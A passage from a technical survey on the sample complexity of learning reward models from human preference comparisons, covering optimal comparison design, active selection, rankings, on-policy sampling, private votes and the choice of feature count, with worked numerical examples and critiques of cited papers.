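A *bilinear preference model* drops the assumption that each response has a reward. The log-odds that response a₁ beats a₂ are φ(a₁)ᵀMφ(a₂), where M is a d × d matrix that changes sign when transposed, so swapping the responses reverses the odds. If one feature is constant, the linear reward model is a special case in which M has rank 2.

A rank-2 matrix can also represent the cycle from the previous section, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. It does so when the three responses are placed at equal angles around a circle and the log-odds that one response beats another are 1.27 times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. With 2048 features, an unrestricted M has about 2.1 million free parameters, and a rank-2 M has 4,093, roughly twice as many as a linear reward.

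Lee, Hong and colleagues study a learner that explores, estimates M with a nuclear-norm penalty, and then commits to a policy. Their bound on the learner's total loss over T rounds grows like √(qT) when M has rank 2q, so they describe it as free of polynomial factors in d. But the bound also contains a factor of 1/C_min, where C_min is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under the exploration policy.

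The paper assumes that feature vectors have length at most 1, so the d eigenvalues add up to at most 1 and C_min can't exceed 1/d, which is 1/2,048 for 2,048 features. The paper's hypercube example, where C_min stays near 1, breaks this assumption if the entries are ±1, because the vectors then have length √d. With C_min = 1/d, the bound grows like d√(qT). Low rank still helps, since the corresponding √T bound for the paper's greedy method, which doesn't use low rank, grows like d^2.5 √T.

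## Does it matter which responses are compared?

A designer can often choose which responses annotators compare, and this choice determines how well n votes cover the d feature directions. Sparsity and low rank, in contrast, are assumptions about people's preferences, which a designer cannot change.

The choice of compared pairs affects the errors on individual pairs. For a pair with feature difference z, the variance of the error is about 4zᵀΣ⁻¹z/n, where Σ is determined by the compared pairs. When rewards are nearly equal, however, the semi-norm error in large samples is about the same for any set of pairs that spans all d directions.

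### Optimal design

Suppose the designer has a pool of candidate pairs and decides what share of the votes each one gets. An *optimal design* is the set of shares that minimizes the largest value of zᵀΣ⁻¹z in the pool. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that if the candidates span all d directions, this largest value is exactly d under an optimal design.

The maximum of zᵀΣ⁻¹z cannot be below d, because zᵀΣ⁻¹z always averages d over the compared pairs. It equals d when the shares of votes given to each pair maximize log det Σ. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues of Σ, so it is large only if the compared pairs cover every direction. Moving a small share of the votes to a pair z changes log det Σ at the rate zᵀΣ⁻¹z − d. When log det Σ is at its maximum, no such move can raise it, so zᵀΣ⁻¹z is at most d for every candidate pair.

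Suppose each answer has two features, its length in hundreds of words and whether it cites a source. The pool contains three kinds of pair. In kind A, the first answer is a hundred words longer, so z = (1, 0). In kind B, only the first answer cites a source, so z = (0, 1). In kind C, both are true, so z = (1, 1). If 98% of the pool is kind A, random sampling gives the first row of the table.

| Shares of A, B and C | zᵀΣ⁻¹z for A | for B | for C | Largest standard error after 1,200 votes |
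|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.0 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 0.41 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.12 |
| One third each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.08 |

The semi-norm error is about 0.08 in all three designs. Random sampling estimates the effect of length well but the effect of sources badly. It would need about 30,000 votes to match the equal split on kinds B and C. Testing the two features separately is not optimal either, because the errors on length and sources add up in kind C.

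Choosing comparisons well can therefore fix poor coverage, but it cannot remove the factor d. With 2048 features, even the best design needs the usual 33,000 comparisons for a standard error of 0.5. With that design, the standard error applies to every pair in the pool, not only a typical one.

The gain from choosing which pairs to compare depends on how uneven the pool is. If the feature differences in a pool of a million pairs are independent and normal, random sampling gives a largest zᵀΣ⁻¹z of about 2,370. The lowest achievable value is 2,048, so choosing the pairs optimally would save only about 14% of the comparisons.

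The criterion also favours pairs with large feature differences, since doubling z quadruples a pair's contribution to Σ. But when the difference is so large that one response is almost certain to win, the vote provides little information. For a single weight, a vote is most informative when the reward difference is about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

### Choosing pairs as the votes arrive

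Das and colleagues construct an example in which random sampling of prompts fails. It has 10,000 prompts with two responses each. The feature difference between the responses is (1, 0) for all but one prompt, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true parameter is 18.4 × (1/2, √3/2), so the better response's reward is 9.2 higher at every prompt.

If annotators judge 100 randomly chosen prompts, there is a 98% chance that the odd prompt is not among them and the better response wins every vote. The MLE in a ball of radius 18.4 is then (18.4, 0), which gives the wrong response the higher reward at the odd prompt, for a loss of 9.2. The theorem measures the loss at the worst prompt, but the average loss over all prompts in this example is below 0.001, so the failure matters only to a developer who cares about rare prompts.

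Their method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), chooses each comparison in light of the earlier ones:

1. Compute the MLE from the votes so far.
2. Add up xxᵀ over the past comparisons, each weighted by the logistic slope at the current estimate, and add a small multiple of the identity. Call the result H.
3. For each prompt, find the two responses whose feature difference z has the largest uncertainty, √(zᵀH⁻¹z).
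4. Ask for a vote on the prompt whose pair has the largest uncertainty of all.
5. When the budget runs out, average all the estimates and pick the response with the highest reward under that average.

In the example, APO reaches the odd prompt by its second vote. If the better response wins both votes, the MLE equals the true parameter.

Each vote raises log det H by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of the chosen pair. Over T votes, log det H can grow only in proportion to d log T, so the squared uncertainties must shrink roughly like d/T. APO always picks the most uncertain pair, so the same limit applies to every other pair. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the loss at the worst prompt is therefore at most d/√(γT). The factor is d rather than √d because the bound covers the worst case. With d = 2048 features and reward differences of at most 1, the bound falls to 0.5 only after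 about 85 million votes.

The version that Das and colleagues tested works in batches and leaves out the slopes. They first used a sentiment classifier to label pairs of film reviews written by GPT-2, an early language model. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A language model trained with an APO reward model beat one trained with a reward model built from random pairs in 60% of comparisons, even though the APO reward model used a quarter as many labels.

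They found the same 60% win rate on the Anthropic dialogue data, with 2,000 labels for each method. They built that training pool so that more than half the pairs were close calls, which they expected to hurt random sampling. The results show that selection can help a great deal in a pool with many uninformative pairs, but not how much it would help in an ordinary pool.

### Planning the votes in advance

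APO needs the votes on earlier comparisons before it can choose the next one. Dope, the method in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, computes the whole plan before any votes are collected. There are L questions with K answers each, and annotators rank all K answers to a question. For each question i, Dope puts the feature differences of all K(K − 1)/2 pairs of answers into a matrix Aᵢ. It then gives each question a share of the rankings, choosing the shares that maximize log det of the sum of AᵢAᵢᵀ weighted by those shares. Finally, it draws questions in those proportions and fits θ to the rankings.

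Mukherjee and colleagues prove a version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem for such matrices. For each list, they sum zᵀV⁻¹z over all pairs, where V is the weighted sum of AᵢAᵢᵀ, and they choose the weights to minimize the largest of these sums. The smallest possible maximum is again d, and some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 lists.

That limit is 666 lists for 36 features, but about 2.1 million for 2048 features, which is far more than most budgets. The theorems assume that each list gets a whole number of votes, and rounding up could add one vote per list, so this guarantee has little practical value for language-model features.

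Their bound on the largest squared error in any list is proportional to K⁶d²/n. They also note that when annotators give each answer a numerical score, d²/n improves to d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, if the set of feature vectors is finite.

In the experiments, Dope needed far fewer rankings than the closest competing method. On the Nectar data, that method was a version of APO extended to lists.

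| Data | Answers per question | Features | Rankings used by the closest method | Rankings Dope needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

These conditions are favourable because Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a parameter to the real preferences and then simulated new rankings from it. The model was therefore correct by construction, and the choice of questions could not shift the parameter that the estimate approaches. The features were also low-dimensional random projections of text embeddings, so the savings may not carry over to thousands of features.

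Dope does not use the logistic slopes because they depend on the unknown θ*. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design and found no benefit for K = 2.

### How much is a ranking worth?

An annotator who ranks K responses compares all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The usual model for rankings, the *Plackett-Luce model*, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each time, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

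Zhu and colleagues compare two ways of fitting θ to rankings. The joint MLE maximizes the probability of the whole ranking. The split estimator, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, breaks each ranking into pairs and treats each pair as a separate Bradley-Terry comparison. They prove that both converge and that the joint MLE has lower variance in large samples. The split estimator loses information because the pairs in one ranking are not independent. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C.

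When rewards are nearly equal, choosing the best of m responses gives as much information about θ as 2(1 − 1/m) votes on random pairs of them, which is less than two votes however large m is. A full ranking of K responses is a series of such choices, and adding them up gives the equivalent of 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/K) votes. A similar calculation for the split estimator gives 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) votes.

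| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Value in single votes, joint MLE | Value in single votes, split estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

The joint MLE's advantage is 4% for three responses and 14% for nine. By this calculation, about 2,700 rankings of nine responses would replace the 33,000 comparisons needed for 2048 features. Ranking mostly saves reading, since an annotator reads nine responses instead of about 25. Sorting nine responses two at a time still takes around 19 judgments, more than the 12 comparisons each ranking replaces.

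The published bounds increase with K, the number of responses per ranking. Mukherjee and colleagues quote the bound of Zhu and colleagues on the squared semi-norm error as K⁴(d + log(1/δ))/n for n rankings. Going from two responses to nine makes this bound 410 times larger, although the large-sample error becomes 12 times smaller. Both can happen because an upper bound can be loose, and Mukherjee and colleagues note that this one may not be tight in K.

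#### A bound that improves with K

Lee and colleagues, who study comparisons of more than two responses, prove that larger sets help. In each round, their learner receives a random prompt and starts with the two responses whose comparison would be most informative. It adds responses as long as the set's average uncertainty doesn't fall, up to a total of K. The annotator ranks the set, and the learner updates its estimate.

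If every set has K responses, the leading term of their bound on the average loss after T rounds is d/√(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can do better than d/(K√T) in the worst case. They describe the two bounds as matching, but the bounds differ by a factor of √K. The number of rankings needed to reach a given loss therefore falls at least as fast as 1/K and at most as fast as 1/K². The calculation above suggests 1/K, since the value of a ranking grows in proportion to K.

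The bound for the split estimator has a second term, d²e^(6B)/T, where B is the maximum allowed length of θ*. With 2048 features and B = 1, the leading term becomes the larger of the two only after about a trillion rounds. For the joint likelihood, the second term is K⁴ times as large.

In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that the split version did better than the joint one, which seems to conflict with the result of Zhu and colleagues. They attribute this to the joint version having to approximate an average over possible rankings when it chooses a set. If so, its disadvantage comes from choosing responses, not from estimating θ. They also ran the split version on two real sets of prompts with 2048 features, using a reward model to produce the rankings, and report that the loss fell as K grew. These results are based on the number of rankings, not the time annotators spend on them.

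### Sampling from the improving policy

A designer can change which responses are compared without solving a design problem, by drawing new responses from the latest version of the model. Suppose the original model produces a certain kind of good response once in 1,000 tries. Among 10,000 pairs of its responses, only about 20 contain one response of that kind and one of another. If training makes that kind half of all responses, about 5,000 of 10,000 new pairs do.

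*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the Bradley-Terry model by adjusting the language model's own response probabilities instead of training a separate reward model. In their theory, the log of each response's probability changes by a linear function of its features, so the problem is again to estimate a vector θ*.

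Let C measure how poorly a policy within distance R of the target can cover it. C is the largest factor by which the target's responses can vary more than that policy's in some feature direction. Treating d as a constant and ignoring logarithms, Kim and colleagues show that bringing the distance between θ̂ and θ* below ε takes

- at least C/ε² comparisons if all the responses come from the original policy, in the worst case, and
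- about R²/ε² or C log(R/ε) comparisons, whichever is larger, if each new batch comes from the latest policy.

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 and about 3,900. The first batch needs many comparisons because coverage is poor, but each update moves the policy to a region with better coverage, so later batches are more informative.

Language-model features are too numerous for d to be treated as a constant. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of d, so the bounds prove an advantage for sampling from the latest policy only if C is above about dR². For 2048 features and R = 5, that threshold is about 51,000, but C can't exceed e^(2R) in this setting, which is about 22,000. Sampling from the latest policy may still be better there, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

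Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, with ArmoRM as the judge. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo started at 32.0%. Three passes through a fixed data set raised it to 41.3%, while three rounds of fresh sampling raised it to 45.4%. In a second experiment, on summaries, fresh sampling kept improving the model over five rounds, but training on a fixed data set stopped helping after the first pass. However, the fixed-data model reused the first round's labels while the other model received new labels every round, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of better coverage from that of more data.

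#### Combining fresh samples with a design

Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from the latest policy and half from an optimal design computed before training. To compute the design, they first find, for each prompt, a distribution over responses that spreads them evenly around their average features. They then choose how often to use each prompt. Two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. It is of order dR²/ε² per round, where ε is now the error measured on responses from the target policy.

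The factor d remains here too. The theorem also requires ε to be at most of order 1/d, which means billions of comparisons for 2048 features. Computing the design requires a separate optimization for every prompt, which is feasible for a fixed list of candidate responses but not for everything a language model could write.

### The cost of private votes

Some annotators may want to keep their votes private, for instance on political or medical questions. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, study how much more data this privacy requires. They use *label differential privacy*, where ε is now a privacy level. Changing one person's vote can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more protection.

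In the stricter version, each annotator randomizes the vote before sending it. The annotator reports the true vote with probability σ(ε) and the opposite vote otherwise. At ε = 1, 73% of reports are true.

Fitting the ordinary model to these reports would underestimate the reward differences. Accounting for the flips in the likelihood corrects this, but the resulting loss may not be convex. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for that method only when ε is above 2LB, where L bounds the length of the feature vectors. They propose another loss that works at every privacy level. If p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, a reported win costs

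−σ(ε) log p + (1 − σ(ε)) log(1 − p)

If a response is reported as losing the comparison, the loss function has the same formula with p and 1 − p exchanged. Averaged over the random flips, the loss function equals the ordinary log-loss times 2σ(ε) − 1. It is also convex in θ, because each flip only adds a term linear in θ.

The semi-norm error of this estimator is of order √(d/n) × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), with a factor of 1/γ. This exceeds the error from using the true votes by an amount of order √(d/n)/(e^ε − 1). Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid an extra error of this order when annotators randomize their own votes. Their proof adds a step to the lower-bound proof for ordinary votes, showing that randomized votes carry less information about which candidate parameter is true.

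For nearly equal rewards, randomization multiplies the data needed by ((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))².

| Privacy level ε | Share of true reports | Data multiplied by | Comparisons for 2048 features and an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 100% | 1 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 | 56,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 | 153,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 16.7 | 546,000 |

Randomizing votes for privacy increases the data needed more when pairs are lopsided. If the better response wins 92% of the true votes, randomization at ε = 1 multiplies the data needed by 13, because the flipped votes far outnumber the few genuine votes for the worse response. The best pairs to compare are therefore more evenly matched when votes are private.

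Privacy adds less error if annotators trust the developer with their true votes and only the published estimate has to be private. Chowdhury and colleagues find that the extra error is then proportional to 1/(εn), times a power of d. This shrinks faster than √(d/n) as the number of votes grows, so with enough data privacy adds almost nothing to the total error.

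## How many features should a reward model have?

A designer could avoid choosing features by giving every response its own score, as in the ranking problem. That works when there are few items and many votes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite a chatbot arena in which people cast more than 1.7 million votes on 130 language models. By the formula 4d/n, the typical error in a score difference is about 0.02. In reward-model data, annotators usually see each response only once, so n comparisons would have to determine 2n scores.

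Features solve this problem by letting many responses share the same weights. But with too few features, no choice of weights matches people's preferences, no matter how many votes the designer collects.

### Approximation error and estimation error

*Approximation error* is the gap between the true rewards and the best rewards that the features allow. *Estimation error* is the gap between those best rewards and the ones the designer fits. Adding a feature while keeping the old ones cannot increase the approximation error, because the new feature's weight can be zero. But it increases the estimation error, which grows in proportion to d/n.

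Suppose the true reward differences have a standard deviation of 1, and the designer adds features in order of usefulness. As an assumption, let the first d features leave a fraction 1/d of the variance unexplained. Treating the rewards as nearly equal, the total squared error is about

1/d + 4d/n

This sum is smallest at d = √n/2, where the two parts are equal and add up to 4/√n. If usefulness falls off more slowly, so that the unexplained fraction is 1/√d, the best number of features is (n/8)^(2/3).

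| Comparisons n | Best d if 1/d is unexplained | Root mean square error | Best d if 1/√d is unexplained | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.36 | 25 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.20 | 116 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 158 | 0.11 | 539 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.06 | 2,500 | 0.17 |

The best number of features grows with the amount of data, but more slowly. The error falls more slowly than it would with a fixed set of features that could represent the true reward exactly, because some of the new data goes towards estimating the weights of the added features.

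Using too many features raises the error mainly when data are scarce. With 10,000 comparisons and the faster decay, using 2048 features instead of 50 raises the error from 0.20 to about 0.9, close to the error of 1 from predicting a tie for every pair. The true error would be even higher, because the formula understates it at five comparisons per feature. With a million comparisons, 2048 features give an error of 0.09 instead of 0.06.

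By this calculation, a new feature is worth adding if it reduces the unexplained squared reward difference by more than 4/n. If 2,048 uncorrelated features all matter equally, each explains 1/2,048 of the variance, so every feature is worth adding when n is above 8,192 and none is worth adding below that. An intermediate number is best only if some features matter more than others and the designer can tell which. Designers often use the top principal components, but these are the directions in which the features vary most, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most to annotators. A ridge penalty or sparse selection avoids fixing d in advance.

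Leaving out features also changes the scale of the remaining weights, even when the omitted features are unrelated to the others. The omitted features add noise to the votes beyond what the Bradley-Terry model includes, which shrinks every fitted reward difference. If the omitted part of the reward difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the remaining weights shrink by about 15%. As with inflated estimates, the change of scale matters for training a policy with a KL penalty but not for ranking.

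### Do finer features create disagreements that no reward can fit?

The calculation above assumes that all annotators share one θ*. When they don't, their pooled votes can contain cycles even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose three annotators give responses A, B and C the rewards (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). On average across the annotators, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 53% of the time. Tripling the rewards raises each figure to 64%.

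Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how the choice of features affects such cycles. They allow the reward to be any function of the features, not only a weighted sum, and they assume unlimited votes. Let p be the pooled probability that the first response in a pair wins, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs with the same features. The excess log-loss of a reward, compared with a model that predicts p exactly, is the sum of two averages:

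- the *embedding loss*, KL(p, p̃), which arises because the features merge responses that annotators tell apart
- the *agreement cost*, KL(p̃, q), where q is the model's prediction, which arises when no set of scores reproduces p̃

The split is exact because a model makes the same prediction for all pairs with the same features, so the votes on those pairs affect its fit only through their average.

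In the paper's example, three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. A reward that uses only the first feature gives the first and third responses the same score, so it predicts a tie between them. A reward that uses both features can give all three different scores, but it still can't match these preferences exactly, because reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero and the log-odds here add up to 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08.

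As in the paper, the two responses in each pair are independent random draws, so a third of the pairs compare a response with itself.

| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The second feature turns embedding loss into agreement cost but leaves the total unchanged. In both cases, the model does best by scoring all three responses equally.

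In general, the total cannot rise either, as long as the finer features include the coarser ones and the designer fits the reward freely. Any reward built on the coarser features can also be built on the finer ones, so the lowest possible loss stays the same or falls. The agreement cost of the best reward can therefore grow by no more than the embedding loss shrinks.

#### The lower bound

Dong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both the smallest and the largest set of features can be suboptimal. They base this on a lower bound for the excess loss:

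2e_d + (ℓ²/2)P_d

Here e_d is the mean squared gap between p and p̃, and P_d is the weighted chance that three random responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability at least 1/2 + δ. The weight is at most 1/4 and is smaller for lopsided pairs. Finally, ℓ is the log-odds of the probability 1/2 + δ.

The first term comes from Pinsker's inequality, by which the KL divergence between two votes is at least twice the squared difference in their probabilities. The second term comes from cycles of three responses. Around such a cycle, the log-odds add up to at least 3ℓ while the model's reward differences add up to zero, so the errors on the three pairs add up to at least 3ℓ. The sum of their squares is then at least 3ℓ², and the curvature of the log-loss turns this into a lower bound on the loss.

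As the features become finer, e_d cannot rise. The paper proves that P_d is at least a constant minus 3e_d/δ², though P_d need not rise steadily. The constant reflects the cycles in the true preferences, so strong cycles must show up in P_d once the features are fine enough.

These results don't prove that an intermediate number of features is best. Combining the two results gives a lower bound of the form "constant minus c·e_d", where c is always at least 22, and this bound never falls as features become finer. A lower bound can also rise or fall while the true loss stays the same. In the three-response example, the original bound falls from 0.037 with one feature to 0.012 with two, but the true loss is 0.038 in both cases.

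The argument that the total cannot rise has one technical gap. The theorem covers only rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than p̃ on any pair. This restriction changes with the features, so a reward that satisfies it for coarse features may violate it for finer ones. The experiments, however, do not seem to impose this restriction.

#### Tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues first tested their theory on synthetic preferences from several types of annotator, with a cyclic component that differed between types. They gave each item a random binary code and used its first d digits as features. They then used three real data sets, Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot answers), and computed the features with pretrained sentence encoders. For each d, they grouped the items with the same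 features and fitted one score per group by gradient descent.

They report that the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in every case as d increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate d, though they say only that this may be true for MT-Bench.

The first two findings match the theory, but the third needs another explanation. The total should never rise when the features are nested and the reward is fully fitted. It could rise if gradient descent stops too early, since finer groups mean more scores to fit, or if the features in the real data are not nested.

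The paper reports similar curves for DPO. These come from averaging a fixed policy's implied rewards within each group, so they don't show the lowest possible loss at each d. Averaging can also lower the loss simply by shrinking rewards that were too large.

#### Does more data remove the cost?

More votes reduce the estimation error but not the agreement cost, which depends only on the true probabilities. Removing it requires a different model, such as one with separate weights for each annotator or the bilinear model of cyclic preferences.

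A measured agreement cost can include estimation error, because small samples produce cycles by chance. If annotators find three responses equally good and each pair gets one vote, the votes form a cycle a quarter of the time. Finer features leave fewer votes per group, so they create more of these accidental cycles. Dong and colleagues measured both losses on the full real data sets rather than on held-out votes, so part of the rise they found may come from noise that more data would remove.

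An intermediate number of features can therefore be best in practice, probably because of the d/n term. Disagreement between annotators adds a minimum error, which limits the gain from better features.

#### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often train the features and the reward together, and Dong and colleagues ask whether this finds the best balance. They model a loop in which the developer fits a reward, reweights the responses in proportion to e^(βr) so that high-reward responses become more common, and then fits again on the new responses. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next, and that the loop can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward. In a synthetic test over ten rounds, the total excess loss rose.

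This result is more about the changing responses than the joint training. Nothing in the loop keeps the responses close to a reference model, so any difference in reward keeps shifting them. On a fixed data set, joint training minimizes the total loss directly, and the balance between the loss's two parts doesn't matter.

### What if the features are wrong?

The theory so far also assumes that the designer computes each feature correctly. In the running example, suppose a classifier judges whether an answer is correct and is wrong 10% of the time. Half of all answers are correct, and being correct adds 1 to the reward. The probability that an answer is correct is then 0.9 if the classifier marks it correct and 0.1 if it marks it wrong, so the best weight on the classifier's output is about 0.8 instead of 1. Even with that weight, the predicted reward difference between two answers has a root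 mean square error of about 0.42. More votes cannot reduce this error, because they don't show which answers the classifier misjudged.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyse a more elaborate version of this problem in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. Their learner sees only part of its environment, much as an assistant sees a user's messages but not the user's goals. It uses a learned model to estimate the hidden state at each step and computes features from the estimates. People's votes depend on the correct features, but the learner fits θ using the inaccurate ones.

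The usual proof relies on the gradient at θ* containing only noise. With inaccurate features, the prediction at θ* is itself off, and the gradient has a systematic part that doesn't average out. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the two parts separately. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the error, measured by the data covariance plus ζ times the identity, is

√d/(γ√n) + ε/(γ√ζ) + √ζ

where ε is the average error in the estimated states. Their choice of ζ is roughly proportional to ε, which makes the last two terms of order √ε. Only the first term shrinks as votes accumulate.

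A floor in an upper bound doesn't prove that the error has a floor, as the paper notes. The classifier example shows that a floor can be real, but the one in this bound is too high to be informative. In the paper's simulation, the bound's last two terms add up to about 8 at the smallest state error tested, ε = 0.05, but the parameter set and the features are so small that the error can't exceed about 4.4.

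The simulation is more useful for showing the trend. It used five features, between 10 and 50,000 comparisons, and 100 trials for each setting. The median error fell with more comparisons, and with the same number of comparisons it was generally larger when the state estimates were worse.

### Adding a few features to a text model

A few well-chosen features add very little estimation error. With 160,000 comparisons, four extra weights add about 0.0001 to the squared error, so they are worth including if they explain even a tiny part of the votes.

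*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested this on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. They fine-tuned ten pretrained models to score responses, then added four features to each: the response's length, a toxicity score, an indicator for refusals, and the similarity between prompt and response. The reward was a weighted sum of the text features, the four new features, and products of text features with new ones.

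The table shows the two measures they report for the best model, a version of DeBERTa-v3-large. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. ROC-AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Features | ROC-AUC | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
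| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

Across the ten models, the four features raised ROC-AUC by 0.07 to 0.10 and pairwise accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points.

These gains are surprisingly large, because the text already determines all four features and they differ little between chosen and rejected responses. Chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. About 72% to 73% of both contain a refusal by the paper's measure, and the similarity scores are almost identical. The four separate gains in ROC-AUC add up to 0.16, but all four features together give a gain of 0.10, so the features seem to overlap more than they reinforce each other. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the features help through their interactions, and each could still interact with the text.

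The tables also give no error bars. A useful control would be to shuffle the four features among the responses and retrain the model. If accuracy still rose, the gain would come from the larger scoring layer or the training procedure rather than the information in the features.

### What replaces d when training changes the features?

Most developers train the whole network, so the features also depend on the votes, and the number of entries in the last layer no longer measures how flexible the model is. For example, if the network's final score were treated as its only feature, d would be 1, and the formula 4d/n would give an error of 0.5 after 16 comparisons, whatever the size of the network.

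#### The logarithm of the number of candidates

The simplest replacement applies when the learner picks from N candidate reward functions, one of which is correct. Let p be the true probability that the first response wins and q a candidate's prediction. Define h² as the average over the compared pairs of

1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q))

This is zero only if the candidate predicts every probability correctly. By Markov's inequality, applied to the square root of the likelihood ratio, the chance that a wrong candidate fits n votes at least as well as the correct one is at most e^(−nh²). Adding up these chances over N candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the MLE has

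h² ≤ log(N/δ)/n

So log N replaces d. When rewards are nearly equal, h² is about 1/32 of the squared error in the reward difference. Choosing among 1,000 candidates then takes about 1,300 comparisons for a root mean square error of 0.5 with 95% confidence, regardless of how many weights each candidate has.

For a fine grid of linear rewards, log N is roughly proportional to d, so counting gives the same result as the earlier theory up to a logarithmic factor. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, log N is about 11 billion, and the same calculation gives a requirement of more than a trillion comparisons. Developers succeed with far fewer, so counting every possible network greatly overestimates the number needed.

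#### Rademacher complexity

A second measure asks how well the model can fit coin tosses. Let s₁, …, s_n be random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The *Rademacher complexity* of a class of reward functions is

R_n = E max (1/n) ∑ᵢ sᵢ × (reward difference on pair i)

where the maximum is over the functions in the class. The slope of the log-loss is never more than 1 in size, and a standard argument then bounds the expected excess loss of the best-fitting function by 2R_n.

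For linear rewards, R_n is at most BL/√n, where L bounds the feature differences. Like the earlier bound for short parameter vectors, this doesn't contain d. R_n can also stay small for a network with many weights if training or constraints keep the weights small. In such cases, however, the bound shrinks no faster than 1/√n. If a network is flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of votes by assigning differences of +R and −R at will, R_n equals R, and the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing.

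#### An exponent that contains d

Sun and colleagues prove a bound for a model between the two extremes. The features are known and fixed, but the reward can be any sufficiently smooth function of them, which a small neural network learns from the votes. The theorem bounds the average KL divergence between true and predicted votes, with very large log-ratios capped. Apart from logarithms and constants, the bound shrinks like

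n^(−b/(b + d))

where b increases with the smoothness of the true preference probabilities and with a second regularity condition. It assumes that training comes close to the best fit the network can achieve.

The number of features, d, counts the unknown weights in a linear model, but here it counts the inputs of an unknown function, and the data must in effect cover a d-dimensional space. With b = 4, halving the bound takes 3.4 times as many comparisons for three features and about 10^154 times as many for 2048 features.

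No reward model could learn at that rate, so smoothness alone cannot explain why reward models work. Real rewards must have more structure. For example, they may be close to linear in the features or depend on only a few combinations of them. The theorem also assumes fixed features, so it doesn't cover a network trained end to end.

### Learning a reward or learning the policy directly

DPO skips the reward model, which raises the question of whose dimension matters. Suppose the policy has the form

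π(a|s) proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(w·ψ(s, a))

where ψ has d_P features. DPO treats (1/η) log(π/π₀) as the reward and fits it to the votes. The normalizing constant is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, and the implied reward difference is w·(ψ(s, a₁) − ψ(s, a₀))/η. DPO is then logistic regression on d_P feature differences, and its squared error in large samples is about 4d_P/n when rewards are nearly equal. A separate reward model with d_R features has an error of about 4d_R/n.

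If the reward and the policy use the same features, reward modelling and DPO fit the same model to the same comparisons and, with matching parameter sets, arrive at the same policy. If 100 features describe the reward but the policy needs 2,048, the reward model reaches an error of 0.5 after 1,600 comparisons and DPO after 33,000. Reward modelling still has to find the policy that corresponds to the estimated reward, which takes computing time and prompts but no more comparisons.

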